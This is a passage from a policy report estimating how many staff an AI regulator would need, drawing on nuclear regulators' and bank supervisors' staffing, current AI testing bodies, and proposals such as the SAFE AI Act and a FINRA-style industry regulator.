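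The other regulators also buy outside expertise, and the smallest, ANVS, relies on it most. In 2025 it spent €11.6 million on outside services. Most of this went to the national public health institute, RIVM, which helps with radiation inspections and runs a laboratory and a network of radiation monitors. At ANVS's average cost of €116,683 per employee, €11.6 million would pay for 99 people, nearly half as many as ANVS employs. The actual number of people it pays for is lower because some of the money goes to the laboratory and monitors.

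ONR spent £6.3 million on technical support and research. At its average staff cost, that would pay for about 54 people, or 8 percent of its workforce. ASNR, which now includes the institute, paid only €186,000 for extra outside expertise. It also consults standing groups of experts who are not counted in its staff total, including a 36-member group on reactors.

### How large the fixed staff is

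A straight line fitted to the five totals gives about 400 fixed staff and 27 more per reactor. The fixed staff figure is not far from the 482 in the worked example's middle case, but the agreement is partly luck, because leaving the 1,600 former institute employees out of the French total lowers it to about 270. The line also predicts 428 staff for the Netherlands, twice the actual number. Five countries are too few to settle the fixed staff figure when their regulators have such different duties.

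The Netherlands gives a more direct estimate of the minimum staff a nuclear regulator needs. ANVS regulates the Borssele power reactor, among other duties, with 206 staff and outside help equivalent to at most 99 more. The minimum therefore can't be much above 300, even if it includes all of ANVS's work on hospitals, industry and new projects. ANVS does not publish how many of its staff work on those other duties. If half did, about 100 would remain for Borssele and the research reactors, excluding outside help.

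A reasonable range for the fixed staff is therefore 100 to 300 people. Even 100 is more than five times the NRC's average of 18.4 staff per reactor, so the comparison clearly supports the existence of a minimum staff that a regulator needs regardless of fleet size. It does not show that this minimum explains the differences among the larger fleets. Correcting the British figure removes most of Britain's apparent lead over the United States in staff per reactor, and the French ratio depends on how much of the old institute is included.

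The lower end of the range may also be too low. In its response to an official evaluation, ANVS (2025) acknowledged that the Netherlands had until recently invested little in its own knowledge and capacity compared with larger nuclear countries in Europe. Dutch staffing partly reflected a small nuclear sector that the country had expected to wind down.

A small regulator can also keep its fixed staff down by using other organizations' work. When ANVS revised its main guide to reactor safety in 2025, it compared its requirements line by line with the standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear body, and adopted those standards as far as it could. It also joined five other European regulators in an early review of NUWARD, a small French reactor design. The NRC has a larger fixed staff partly because it writes more of its own rules and develops its own computer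 codes.

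## What the NRC's ratios would mean for a handful of AI developers

For five AI developers, the NRC's staffing ratios would imply a regulatory staff of 10 to more than 600 people. The number depends on which NRC staff are relevant and whether a developer is more like a single reactor or a company that runs several. The lowest figures leave out the staff a regulator needs no matter how few companies it oversees.

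### What corresponds to a reactor

A reactor is a convenient unit for a regulator because it stays in one place for decades, has its own licence and contains the radioactive material that could do harm. Nothing in AI has all three properties, but five units are plausible substitutes: the company, the data centre, the model, the training run and the internal use of an unreleased model.

Companies are easy to count. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. It could, for example, cover any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. American law often regulates banks and insurers as companies because their risky products change quickly. Some AI risks also involve the company as a whole, such as the chance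 that an employee sabotages the systems it relies on for safety.

Counting companies is a weak measure because they vary so much. One developer may have a single leading model and another may have several. Most of Google's employees have nothing to do with frontier models. Nuclear operators also vary widely. Constellation runs 21 reactors and Holtec has one, and the NRC assigns them different numbers of inspectors.

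A data centre looks the most like a nuclear site because it is a large guarded building that inspectors can visit. The main hazard tied to the building is that someone could steal a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and run the model elsewhere. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes requiring companies to protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders. Counting data centres would therefore make sense for security inspections, but not for most other purposes. A developer can run one model in many data centres or rent space in a building full of other companies' software, and an inspector walking among the servers would learn very little about what the model was doing.

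Government testers already work model by model. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported that its AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. A released model has a name and a release date, and much of the hazard lies in what it can do, such as helping someone attack a computer network. But a model is less clearly defined than a reactor. Developers combine several models with other software, and many models perform better when given more time to work through a problem. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many leading ones in maths and coding.

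Models also stay in use for much less time than reactors. If each of the 30 models that AISI has tested counted as a reactor, matching the NRC's ratio of 18.4 staff per reactor would take about 550 people, even though developers have probably replaced many of those models by now.

A training run has a start and an end, and uses a great deal of computing power. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 mathematical operations to train. A later version added a minimum computing cost of $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that dangerous properties are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to assess, which gives regulators good reason to look at it. Training is more like building and starting up a reactor than running one, though.

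Training runs are also hard to measure. They often fail and restart from an earlier point, and it isn't obvious whether the repeated work should count twice. It is also unclear how to count the computing that a developer uses to produce artificial training data, or to keep training a model after its release. The later stages of training once took about 1 percent of the computing, but by 2025 industry observers put their share at 10 to 20 percent. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies might arrange their work to stay just below a limit. A regulator could then spend much of its time auditing training records to find out which models it was responsible for.

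A developer's own use of an unreleased model is probably the closest match to an operating reactor. The model may run day and night with access to the company's systems, and something could go wrong before anyone outside the company has tested it. OpenAI acknowledges that tests tied to a model's release may not give governments enough information. It proposes that certified outside assessors periodically examine "highly capable internal deployments" and how companies monitor them.

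A developer's internal uses of AI are almost impossible to count from outside. A company might run thousands of copies of one model for hundreds of teams, and could reasonably describe that as one deployment or as several hundred. It could also start another deployment in an afternoon, while a new reactor takes years to build.

The most practical choice is to assign staff by company and have them spend much of their time on how each company trains, secures and internally uses its models. The NRC also uses different units for different purposes, setting its minimum number of resident inspectors by site and its annual fee by reactor.

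### Staff for three, five or ten developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American frontier developers at five to ten. Counts limited to companies at the very front range from three to six. Five falls within both ranges, so it is a reasonable central case, with three and ten as the extremes.

The table treats each developer as one reactor, except in the last row, which treats each developer as one site. The staffing figures are those Congress enacted for 2026, with two exceptions. The figure for direct inspection comes from the 2027 request, and the figure for resident inspectors is the NRC's minimum for a site.

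| Staff counted | Per developer | 3 developers | 5 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors, minimum | 2.0 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| Direct inspection | 2.9 | 9 | 15 | 29 |
| Oversight | 5.1 | 15 | 26 | 51 |
| Operating Reactors programme | 14.5 | 44 | 73 | 145 |
| Operating Reactors programme with central support | 18.4 | 55 | 92 | 184 |
| Whole agency, per reactor | 29.5 | 88 | 147 | 295 |
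| Whole agency, per site | 50.9 | 153 | 255 | 509 |

The figures for resident and direct inspectors leave out the staff who support them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requested $65.1 million for its 280 direct inspection staff in 2027, so 15 inspectors without support staff would cost only about $3.5 million a year.

The figure of 92 is the best estimate from simple multiplication because it covers all the NRC's work on operating reactors and little else. If the NRC's expected staff shortage in 2026 affects every programme equally, the figure falls to about 81.

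At the NRC's whole-agency staffing ratios, overseeing five AI developers would take 147 staff if each developer counts as a reactor and 255 if each counts as a site. The second figure is larger only because a site has 1.7 reactors on average, so anyone who prefers it has to explain why an AI company resembles a whole site rather than a single reactor.

### Developers as operating companies

An AI developer is most like a company that operates nuclear reactors. About 21 companies run the 95 American reactors, counting subsidiaries with their parents, though mergers occasionally change the number of companies. Constellation has 21 reactors, Duke Energy has 11 and Southern Nuclear has eight, while six companies have one each.

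| Staff counted | Per operating company | 3 developers | 5 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors, minimum | 5.2 | 16 | 26 | 52 |
| Direct inspection | 13.3 | 40 | 67 | 133 |
| Oversight | 23.1 | 69 | 115 | 231 |
| Operating Reactors programme with central support | 83.2 | 250 | 416 | 832 |
| Whole agency | 133.4 | 400 | 667 | 1,334 |

The minimum for resident inspectors is about 2.6 times the figure in the previous table, because the NRC sets it by site and the average operating company has 2.6 sites. The other figures are about 4.5 times the per-reactor ones, because the average company has 4.5 reactors. Constellation and Duke Energy raise that average. The median company has three reactors. If each of five developers were counted as a company of that size, they would need about 276 staff at 18.4 per reactor, instead of 416.

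The ratio per operating company is a fair comparison only if a developer has several separate things to inspect, as a nuclear operator does. That may be true of a developer with several families of models, each with its own training team and safeguards. A developer that trains one leading model at a time and uses it throughout the company is more like Holtec than Constellation. The comparison is less convincing in that case because the same safeguards and mistakes would apply everywhere.

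### Adding the fixed staff

Simple multiplication leaves out most of the 100 to 300 fixed staff that the comparison with other countries suggested. Subtracting them from the 1,747 people who work on or support the NRC's Operating Reactors programme, and dividing the rest by 95, leaves 15.2 to 17.3 staff for each reactor. For five developers that gives:

100 + (17.3 × 5) ≈ 187 staff

300 + (15.2 × 5) ≈ 376 staff

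A body built on the NRC's pattern would therefore have roughly 190 to 380 people, two to four times as many as the simple ratio gives. Its size would also depend much less on the number of companies. It would need about 150 to 350 staff to oversee three developers and about 270 to 450 to oversee ten, so it could start hiring before anyone had settled exactly which companies it would cover.

Other assumptions give higher totals. The middle case in the earlier worked example, with 482 fixed staff, gives about 550 for five developers. Treating each developer as an average nuclear operating company, and assuming 100 to 300 fixed staff, gives about 490 to 645.

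An AI regulator's fixed staff might be very different from a nuclear regulator's. It would not need specialists in metal fatigue or a network of radiation monitors. But AI has no international safety standards as settled as those that help the Dutch regulator keep its staff small. OpenAI's paper says that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Somebody would have to develop those methods, which would take about as long for three companies as for ten.

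### Inspectors and the workforce they watch

Inspectors have to keep up with the people who work at a plant, and NRC staff per reactor doesn't measure how many there are. An American nuclear plant typically employs 500 to 800 people. A plant with 650 workers and the average of 5.1 direct inspectors per site has one inspector for about every 130 workers and one resident inspector for every 325.

AI developers can employ many more people than a nuclear plant. If a developer with 5,000 employees had 2.9 inspectors, the NRC's ratio for one reactor, each inspector would cover about 1,700 people, some 13 times as many as at a nuclear plant. Matching the plant's ratio of inspectors to employees would take about 39 inspectors for that company and 196 for five companies of that size. Matching only the resident inspectors would take about 15 per company, or 77 in all.

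Many of those 5,000 employees would work in sales, finance or other jobs with little bearing on safety. If only 2,000 did research, engineering or security, the same calculation would give about 16 inspectors per company and 78 for all five. These figures are slightly low because the count of plant employees still includes office staff. Even so, 78 is about five times the 15 inspectors that the per-reactor ratio gives.

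Headcount may also become a worse guide as AI does more of the work. OpenAI reports early signs that AI is speeding up its own development. An inspector may increasingly have to examine records of what a model did instead of questioning the engineer who wrote the code. The number of employees would then understate how much there is to inspect, although inspectors could use AI to read the records.

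### Government bodies that test AI models

The closest thing the US government has to an AI inspectorate is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the government renamed it in 2026.

CAISI's budget is small, and published figures differ because they count different funds. Congress provided $10 million for 2026. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates the centre's funding at about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million government technology loan spread over two years. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists a base of $11.0 million and a 2027 request of $28.0 million.

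NIST's budget doesn't list CAISI's staff separately. According to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the institute's whole AI programme had 82 full-time-equivalent staff in the enacted 2026 budget. IFP assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year in salary and overheads, so $15 million would pay for at most 43 people. After IFP's extra allowances for overheads, contractors and computing, it would pay for about 33. NIST's request would add 34 positions to the AI programme in 2027. Most or all of them are probably for CAISI, because the programme's $17 million increase matches the centre's planned increase.

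The UK's AISI is much larger than CAISI. It has over 100 technical staff, not counting managers and administrators, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's and its funding at almost six times, which implies a budget of nearly $90 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the funding ratio at about eight to one. That ratio counts only CAISI's $10 million appropriation, so it implies an AISI budget of about $80 million.

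| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Authority over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, United States | About 33 to 43, estimated from its 2026 funding | About $15 million in 2026; $28.0 million requested for 2027 | Tests models under voluntary agreements |
| AISI, United Kingdom | Over 100 technical staff in 2025–26 | About $80–90 million | Tests models under access agreements |
| AI Office, European Union | More than 125 in the whole office in 2025 | – | Can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines |

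The European Commission's AI Office is the only one of these bodies with regulatory powers over developers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can require them to hand over documents and evaluate their models. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine companies that break the rules for general-purpose models. Only some of the office's 125 staff work in its AI safety unit, while others write policy or promote the use of AI in Europe. Comparing all of them with the NRC's inspectors would be as misleading as including the NRC staff who license hospitals in a count of reactor inspectors.

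None of the three bodies keeps resident inspectors at AI companies. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists CAISI's duties as testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, helping write voluntary standards, assessing foreign models and representing American interests abroad. That last duty includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. CAISI therefore combines testing with promotion, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did before 1974.

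CAISI's 33 to 43 people outnumber the 10 residents, 15 direct inspectors or 26 oversight staff that the NRC's ratios give for five developers. The United States has no AI inspectors, but someone who used one of those figures as the benchmark could conclude that it has more than enough. The calculation with fixed staff gives 190 to 380 people, and CAISI is roughly a tenth to a quarter of that size. AISI's technical staff alone are at least half of 190.

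More staff would not give CAISI more authority. Transformer reports that CAISI has some of the best technical talent in Washington, but neither the companies nor other federal agencies have to listen to it. It had little influence on the government's decision to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, even though it appears to have tested one of them days earlier. AISI also lacks regulatory powers but seems to have more effect. Anthropic's safety documents for those models, and OpenAI's for GPT-5.6, list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

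CAISI's place in government is also changing. It stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026 and has no permanent director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They are a noticeable share of a staff of about 40. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. ABC News reported that critics feared politics would affect the centre's findings, while others thought the centre might gain prominence and money. AISI is also moving closer to the centre of government. Computer Weekly reported that it would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

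### The cost of a larger body

IFP listed the jobs that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives to CAISI and estimated what each would cost. A limited version of the centre would need $26 million a year, and one that could do everything would need up to $84 million. IFP adds 10 percent to staff costs for other overheads, then another 18 percent for contractors and computing. Working backwards, $84 million would pay for:

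$84 million ÷ (1.10 × 1.18) ÷ $350,000 ≈ 185 staff

The limited version would have about 57 staff. The 185 is close to the lower end of the NRC-based range, 187, but doesn't confirm it, because the two groups would do different work. IFP's staff would test models, study foreign AI and write standards. They would not license companies, inspect them or take enforcement action, so an NRC-style regulator would need people for those jobs as well.

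Congress has discussed sums of this size but has not provided them. Transformer describes a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would authorise $100 million for CAISI, enough for about 220 people at IFP's costs. The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise only $20 million, enough for about 44 people, because House rules limited how much its sponsors could add.

Staffing would matter even more under OpenAI's plan for CAISI. Developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes, not block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline because it had too few people or computers, the company could release the model without penalty. At the NRC, a shortage of reviewers delays the applicant, so companies have a reason to want the agency fully staffed. OpenAI wants Congress to fund CAISI properly before making evaluations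 compulsory, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

At IFP's cost per staff member, an NRC-style body of 190 to 380 staff would cost about $85 million to $170 million a year. Five developers splitting this equally would each pay $17 million to $34 million a year. Southern Nuclear pays the NRC about $47 million a year in annual fees for its eight reactors, before any hourly charges.

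## Supervisors assigned to individual AI developers

The closest AI counterpart to the NRC's resident inspectors would be a team of examiners assigned to one developer. None of the American, British or European bodies that test AI models has such teams, but bank regulators do. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Teams of that size for five AI developers would require 75 to 100 people, while the NRC's ratio per reactor would give 15 inspectors.

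### What continuous supervision involves

In continuous supervision, a team assigned to one company has standing rights to information and discretion over what to examine. Both powers developed in bank regulation. Wills describes information rights as letting supervisors read internal documents and risk assessments, observe meetings and interview employees at every level without first opening a formal investigation. Some financial regulators also require bank staff to discuss business only through company email and phones, so that supervisors can check the conversations later.

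Discretion means that supervisors choose what to look into and how to respond, with options ranging from informal advice to delaying a product. If they could only ask for a fixed list of documents, the company would know in advance what they would see. NRC inspectors have less discretion because they follow written procedures.

The frequency of contact matters too. Large banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and the supervisors make unscheduled inquiries between reports. Software can do some of the monitoring when information arrives in a standard form. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers, uses software to search reports of securities trades for signs of manipulation. But a supervisor has to be present to hear an engineer express worry in a meeting, because such remarks are not reported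 in a standard form.

A dedicated team gets to know one company's technology, managers and habits. It can tell when an answer is unusual for that company, which an inspector who visits once a year probably can't.

Assigning supervisors to a company doesn't require basing them there. NRC resident inspectors work at the plant because the pumps and valves they inspect are there. Bank supervisors mostly work with documents and data, which they can read anywhere. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, tends to keep staff permanently in large banks' offices, while British regulators tend not to. Supervising an AI developer is more like supervising a bank, because most of the work can be done remotely. The main exception is work that requires direct access to a model's weights, which supervisors should do on the company's premises so that no copy has to leave.

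### Bank supervision as a model

Nuclear power and finance are the main industries where regulators assign supervisors to individual companies, and there is a good argument that finance is the better model for AI. Large banks are so complicated that outsiders find it hard to see what risks they are taking, and a regulator needs several people working on one bank to keep up. AI developers are also large companies with millions of customers, and even their own researchers don't fully understand the models they build.

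AI developers also resemble banks in how quickly problems can arise. A medicines regulator can examine a new drug closely before it goes on sale and then check the factory occasionally. Bank supervisors can't rely on a single close inspection in the same way, because a sound bank can get into trouble within days. AI developers still do most of their safety testing around the release of a model, but a model could cause harm earlier, while the company is using it to help develop the next one, and inspectors who came only for the release would miss that.

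Continuous supervision is expensive, so it makes sense only when a failure would do great damage and there are few companies to watch. Bank failures can damage a whole economy, and only eight American bank holding companies receive the most intensive form of Federal Reserve supervision. AI also has few leading developers. There is more disagreement about whether an AI accident could do as much damage as a banking crisis, and anyone who doubts it will find the rest of the argument much less persuasive.

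Bank supervisors have agreed measures of risk, such as value at risk, an estimate of how much a bank could lose over a given period. Nuclear regulators estimate how often a reactor core is likely to be damaged. AI has no accepted equivalent. This strengthens the case for giving supervisors discretion, because a regulator can't yet write good detailed rules, but it also leaves supervisors without a standard to cite when a company disagrees with them.

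The existence of dedicated bank supervisors doesn't prove that they work well, either. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics complained that supervisors had studied banks one at a time and neglected how one bank's trouble could spread to others. Regulators responded with stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a crisis, and more "horizontal" examinations, which look at the same subject in several banks at once. An AI regulator could do the same from the start, for example by comparing how every developer restricts its own AI agents.

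### How large the teams are

The figure of 15 to 20 people per bank is more than a decade old and comes from a period when supervisory staff was growing rapidly. The economists Lucca and Townsend report that the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff had grown by about half since before the crisis, to about 4,500 by 2015. Team sizes may well have changed since, so the figure is better evidence of intensive supervision after a crisis than of normal staffing in 2026.

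The eight teams had 120 to 160 people in total, or roughly 3 percent of the 4,500. The rest supervised other banks or supported supervision more generally. Similarly, resident inspectors make up about 4 percent of the NRC's funded staff. The number of people assigned to a company is therefore a poor guide to the size of its regulator. The Federal Reserve's figure also leaves out staff from other agencies that supervise the same banks.

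A team of 15 to 20 is much larger than the NRC's two or three direct inspectors per reactor, but not far from its 13 per operating company. Part of the apparent gap between nuclear and bank supervision comes from comparing one reactor with an entire bank.

### Government supervisors or outside evaluators

Wills wants public officials to supervise AI developers. In his plan, developers would first send the supervisors regular reports on what they were building, their safety measures and their test results. The supervisors could ask for more information about anything that worried them, and would start by spreading good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence.

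He thinks this would let the government learn about AI without committing to rigid rules too early. Supervisors would also learn about a company's unannounced capabilities and how it was using AI internally. They could stagger the release of new capabilities so that institutions critical to public safety had time to adapt.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, also wants permanent oversight inside the companies, but by independent organisations rather than officials. He imagines "a few people" from such an organisation reading OpenAI's internal Slack messages, sitting in the cafeteria, looking through logs and asking to speak to executives. They would investigate incidents and warn the government if a developer seemed about to do something dangerous. Like Wills, he thinks they should watch the whole company, because the important decision may be how to set up a training run, which developers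 make long before there is a product to test.

Leicht gives several reasons for using outsiders. He doesn't think the government has enough expertise, and he expects departments to keep fighting over who controls AI policy. If a department built a team of examiners and then lost that fight, the team's expertise could go to waste. Existing evaluators also know people in the companies' safety teams, who might stop talking freely if officials joined the conversation. Finally, he considers putting government staff inside private companies too intrusive, and compares it to the Chinese Communist Party's practice.

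Outside evaluators would have little power of their own. If they found a problem, the White House would have to decide whether to act, perhaps by phoning the company's chief executive. Leicht admits that this arrangement is a poor substitute for legislation and gives the president's staff a lot of influence over private firms. He supports it because he doubts that Congress will act in time.

There may not be enough evaluators to do the job. Leicht considers METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, the closest to being ready, with Apollo Research some way behind. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's policy paper, drew a different conclusion from the same shortage. It suggested that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch. That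 seems right if the government can hire the people, but if it can't, existing evaluators could start sooner.

### A normal week for a supervisory team

A team might be assigned to a developer that is training a new model while its staff use an earlier, unreleased one. The team would spend much of its week reading the latest safety test results, incident reports and a list of new tasks given to the unreleased model, all sent by the company. Supervisors would check what the model had permission to do, such as changing the company's code, and which warnings the company's monitoring system had produced.

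Supervisors would also read samples of the model's output and its chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. The developer would remove customers' personal details from the public product's logs before supervisors saw them. For some questions, supervisors would need a "helpful-only" model, a version that the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. This version gives a better idea of what someone could do with the model if its safeguards failed.

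Supervisors would spend part of the week in meetings. They might sit in when the safety team discussed its results, when managers decided whether to give a model more freedom, or when security staff reviewed an attempted break-in. They would talk to engineers regularly and to executives and board members less often. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives an example of a question bank supervisors ask: "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" An AI supervisor might ask the same question of a manager who had released a model despite a worrying test result.

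The team would mostly judge whether the company was managing its risks properly, and leave the managing to the company. But the team would also run longer investigations. If a model did surprisingly well on a safety test, supervisors might repeat the test themselves. If they suspected that someone had tampered with the training data, they might spend several weeks examining it. The evaluators Leicht describes would do some of this work too, but their job would be narrower.

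It is possible to make a rough estimate of how many people this would take. Suppose the team follows five subjects: training, safety testing, security, the company's internal use of AI and its management of risk. Two people on each would allow for holidays and give everyone a knowledgeable colleague, which is also why the NRC keeps at least two residents at a site. Add a team leader and three to five people for longer investigations:

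(5 × 2) + 1 + (3 to 5) = 14 to 16 people

AI models can run day and night, so the team might also want someone on duty at all times. A year has 8,760 hours, and the NRC assumes that an employee does 1,481 hours of direct work per year. Covering every hour would take about six more people, for a total of 20 to 22.

| Team | People per developer | 3 developers | 5 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
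| Leicht's "few people", taken as 3 to 5 | 3–5 | 9–15 | 15–25 | 30–50 |
| Example team | 14–16 | 42–48 | 70–80 | 140–160 |
| Federal Reserve team, 2014 | 15–20 | 45–60 | 75–100 | 150–200 |
| Example team with someone always on duty | 20–22 | 60–66 | 100–110 | 200–220 |

The example depends heavily on its assumptions, and a developer with several leading models might need a larger team. None of the totals includes rule writers, lawyers or other fixed staff. The comparison of nuclear regulators suggests 100 to 300 fixed staff. Adding them to the Federal Reserve figure of 75 to 100 gives 175 to 400 people for five developers. This is close to the NRC-based estimate of 190 to 380, mainly because both use the same figure for fixed staff.

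Even the largest of these teams could read only a tiny share of what the models wrote. The NRC's 1,481 hours a year come to about 28 a week. A supervisor who spent all 28 hours reading records of AI agents' work, at five minutes each, would finish about 340 a week, and a team of 20 would finish about 6,800. If the company ran 5,000 agents and each completed one task an hour, they would produce 6,800 records in less than an hour and a half. Supervisors would need software to pick out the records worth reading, and would have to check that it was picking the right ones.

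### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have proposed the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (SAFE AI Act), which would put government evaluators inside AI companies. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would have these evaluators test models both before internal use and before release. The other two major bills in Congress, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would have independent organisations check models.

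The SAFE AI Act would also give evaluators a good reason to follow a company's work between releases. CAISI could limit how fast a developer increased its models' capabilities, or the resources it put into developing new ones. It could also require a certain amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. CAISI could not enforce these limits by testing finished products, so evaluators would have to know what the company was doing from week to week.

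Maloy, the only Republican among the three sponsors, described the idea as bringing in "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), doesn't mention how many evaluators the government would need, and Hashim and colleagues give no number either. At the Federal Reserve's team size, five companies would need two or three times as many evaluators as CAISI's estimated 33 to 43 staff in 2026.

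The sponsors published an outline of the bill on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The current Congress ends in January 2027, so they will probably have to introduce the bill in the next one. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to stop dangerous models almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if the bill became law in January, evaluators might not begin work until the summer of 2028.

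### A self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA

Another proposal would have the AI industry pay for its own regulator, modelled on FINRA. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and can change its rules. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026), Thomas proposed the model for AI in April 2026, Google published its own version in June, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the idea in July.

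In July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would check AI models with help from the industry. According to Thomas, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, under which the new body would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

In Google's version, companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Thomas would go further by having examiners from his proposed body check how developers chose their data, trained their models and monitored them after release. He would also require models to pass safety tests even if only the company's own staff would use them. A company that disagreed with a finding could appeal to the body's board, then to the government agency and finally to a federal court.

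Thomas wants full-time staff who answer to the board, and separate groups to design tests and enforce rules. He doesn't say how many people the body would employ, and he doesn't assign a team to each developer. His plan could produce continuous supervision or a series of audits, depending on how many examiners the board hired and how it used them.

No such body existed in early December 2026. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated a draft order to create one, but that the effort had stalled. Thomas thinks a voluntary version could begin without Congress, though only a law could make every developer join and follow its rules.

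The White House has instead secured voluntary promises to hire auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which signed an accord with it in September, have each agreed to hire auditors and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. An auditor whom a company hires and can replace is very different from a supervisor with rights of its own, but the arrangement might give evaluators some of the access that Leicht wants.

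Some California lawmakers want something closer to resident inspectors. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported on 8 December that they wanted independent auditors stationed inside the companies that build the most advanced models.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when regulators serve the interests of the companies they oversee instead of the public's. Money is one cause, especially when officials hope for a better-paid job at the company. Familiarity is another, because officials who spend every day with a company's staff may start to share the staff's view of what is reasonable, particularly if they admire them. Wills acknowledges that large differences in pay and technical knowledge between regulators and companies make capture a serious danger in AI.

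Regulatory capture is more likely under continuous supervision than under ordinary inspection. Supervisors have more contact with the company than inspectors do, and more freedom to overlook problems. They keep much of what they learn confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they are too lenient. This confidentiality could also hide a supervisor who makes unreasonable demands or treats one company worse than its rivals.

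Bank regulators have several ways to reduce the danger. Wills has suggested moving supervisors to a different institution at least every five years, sooner than the NRC's seven-year limit for residents. A waiting period can stop supervisors from going straight to a job at a company they supervised. Other officials can review their work, and horizontal examinations can show that one team accepts things that the others don't. These measures should help, but rotation also removes people who have only recently come to understand a complicated company. With five developers, supervisors would have few places to rotate to, and those developers would be among the most likely employers of supervisors who left.

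Private oversight bodies can also have conflicts of interest. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 crisis after taking payment from the companies whose debt they rated. Thomas would give independent members a majority on the board, as FINRA does with 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Nguyen and colleagues warn that public members can develop conflicts of interest over time, so they would also keep industry money away from the people who write the standards.

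Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...*, argues that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Leicht partly agrees. He thinks evaluators would be tougher on companies if the government guaranteed their access, since a company can now stop inviting them. But he accepts that someone in government would still have to supervise the evaluators. The government would need fewer experts if it used outside evaluators, but it would still need some.

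### Dependence on information the company selects

Supervisors can't read everything, so they rely on summaries the company prepares for its managers or for them. The company could leave something embarrassing out of these summaries, and employees could discuss it in person instead of writing it down. Bank supervisors have the same problem even though they can read bank employees' messages.

Defenders of supervision usually reply that both sides have to keep dealing with each other. A company that hides something risks a much longer and more expensive investigation, and supervisors who make unreasonable requests will get less willing cooperation. They add that every other kind of regulation has this problem worse, because inspectors who visit occasionally know even less about what to ask for.

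That is a fair defence of supervision in general, but it depends on what the supervisors have a right to do. Nguyen and colleagues explain that AI companies currently decide for each release what outside evaluators can see, and make them sign confidentiality agreements. Leicht complains that evaluators whom developers invite in after an incident get only six days to investigate. Evaluators in that position can't threaten a company with a deeper investigation. To be useful, a supervisory team would need a legal right to search the company's records directly and choose its own samples, as NRC inspectors do at a plant.

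### Leaks of company secrets

Nguyen and colleagues expect that a body with early access to all the leading models would become one of the most valuable espionage targets in the world. Its findings could also be dangerous, since a report on how well an unreleased model can attack computer networks would interest potential attackers.

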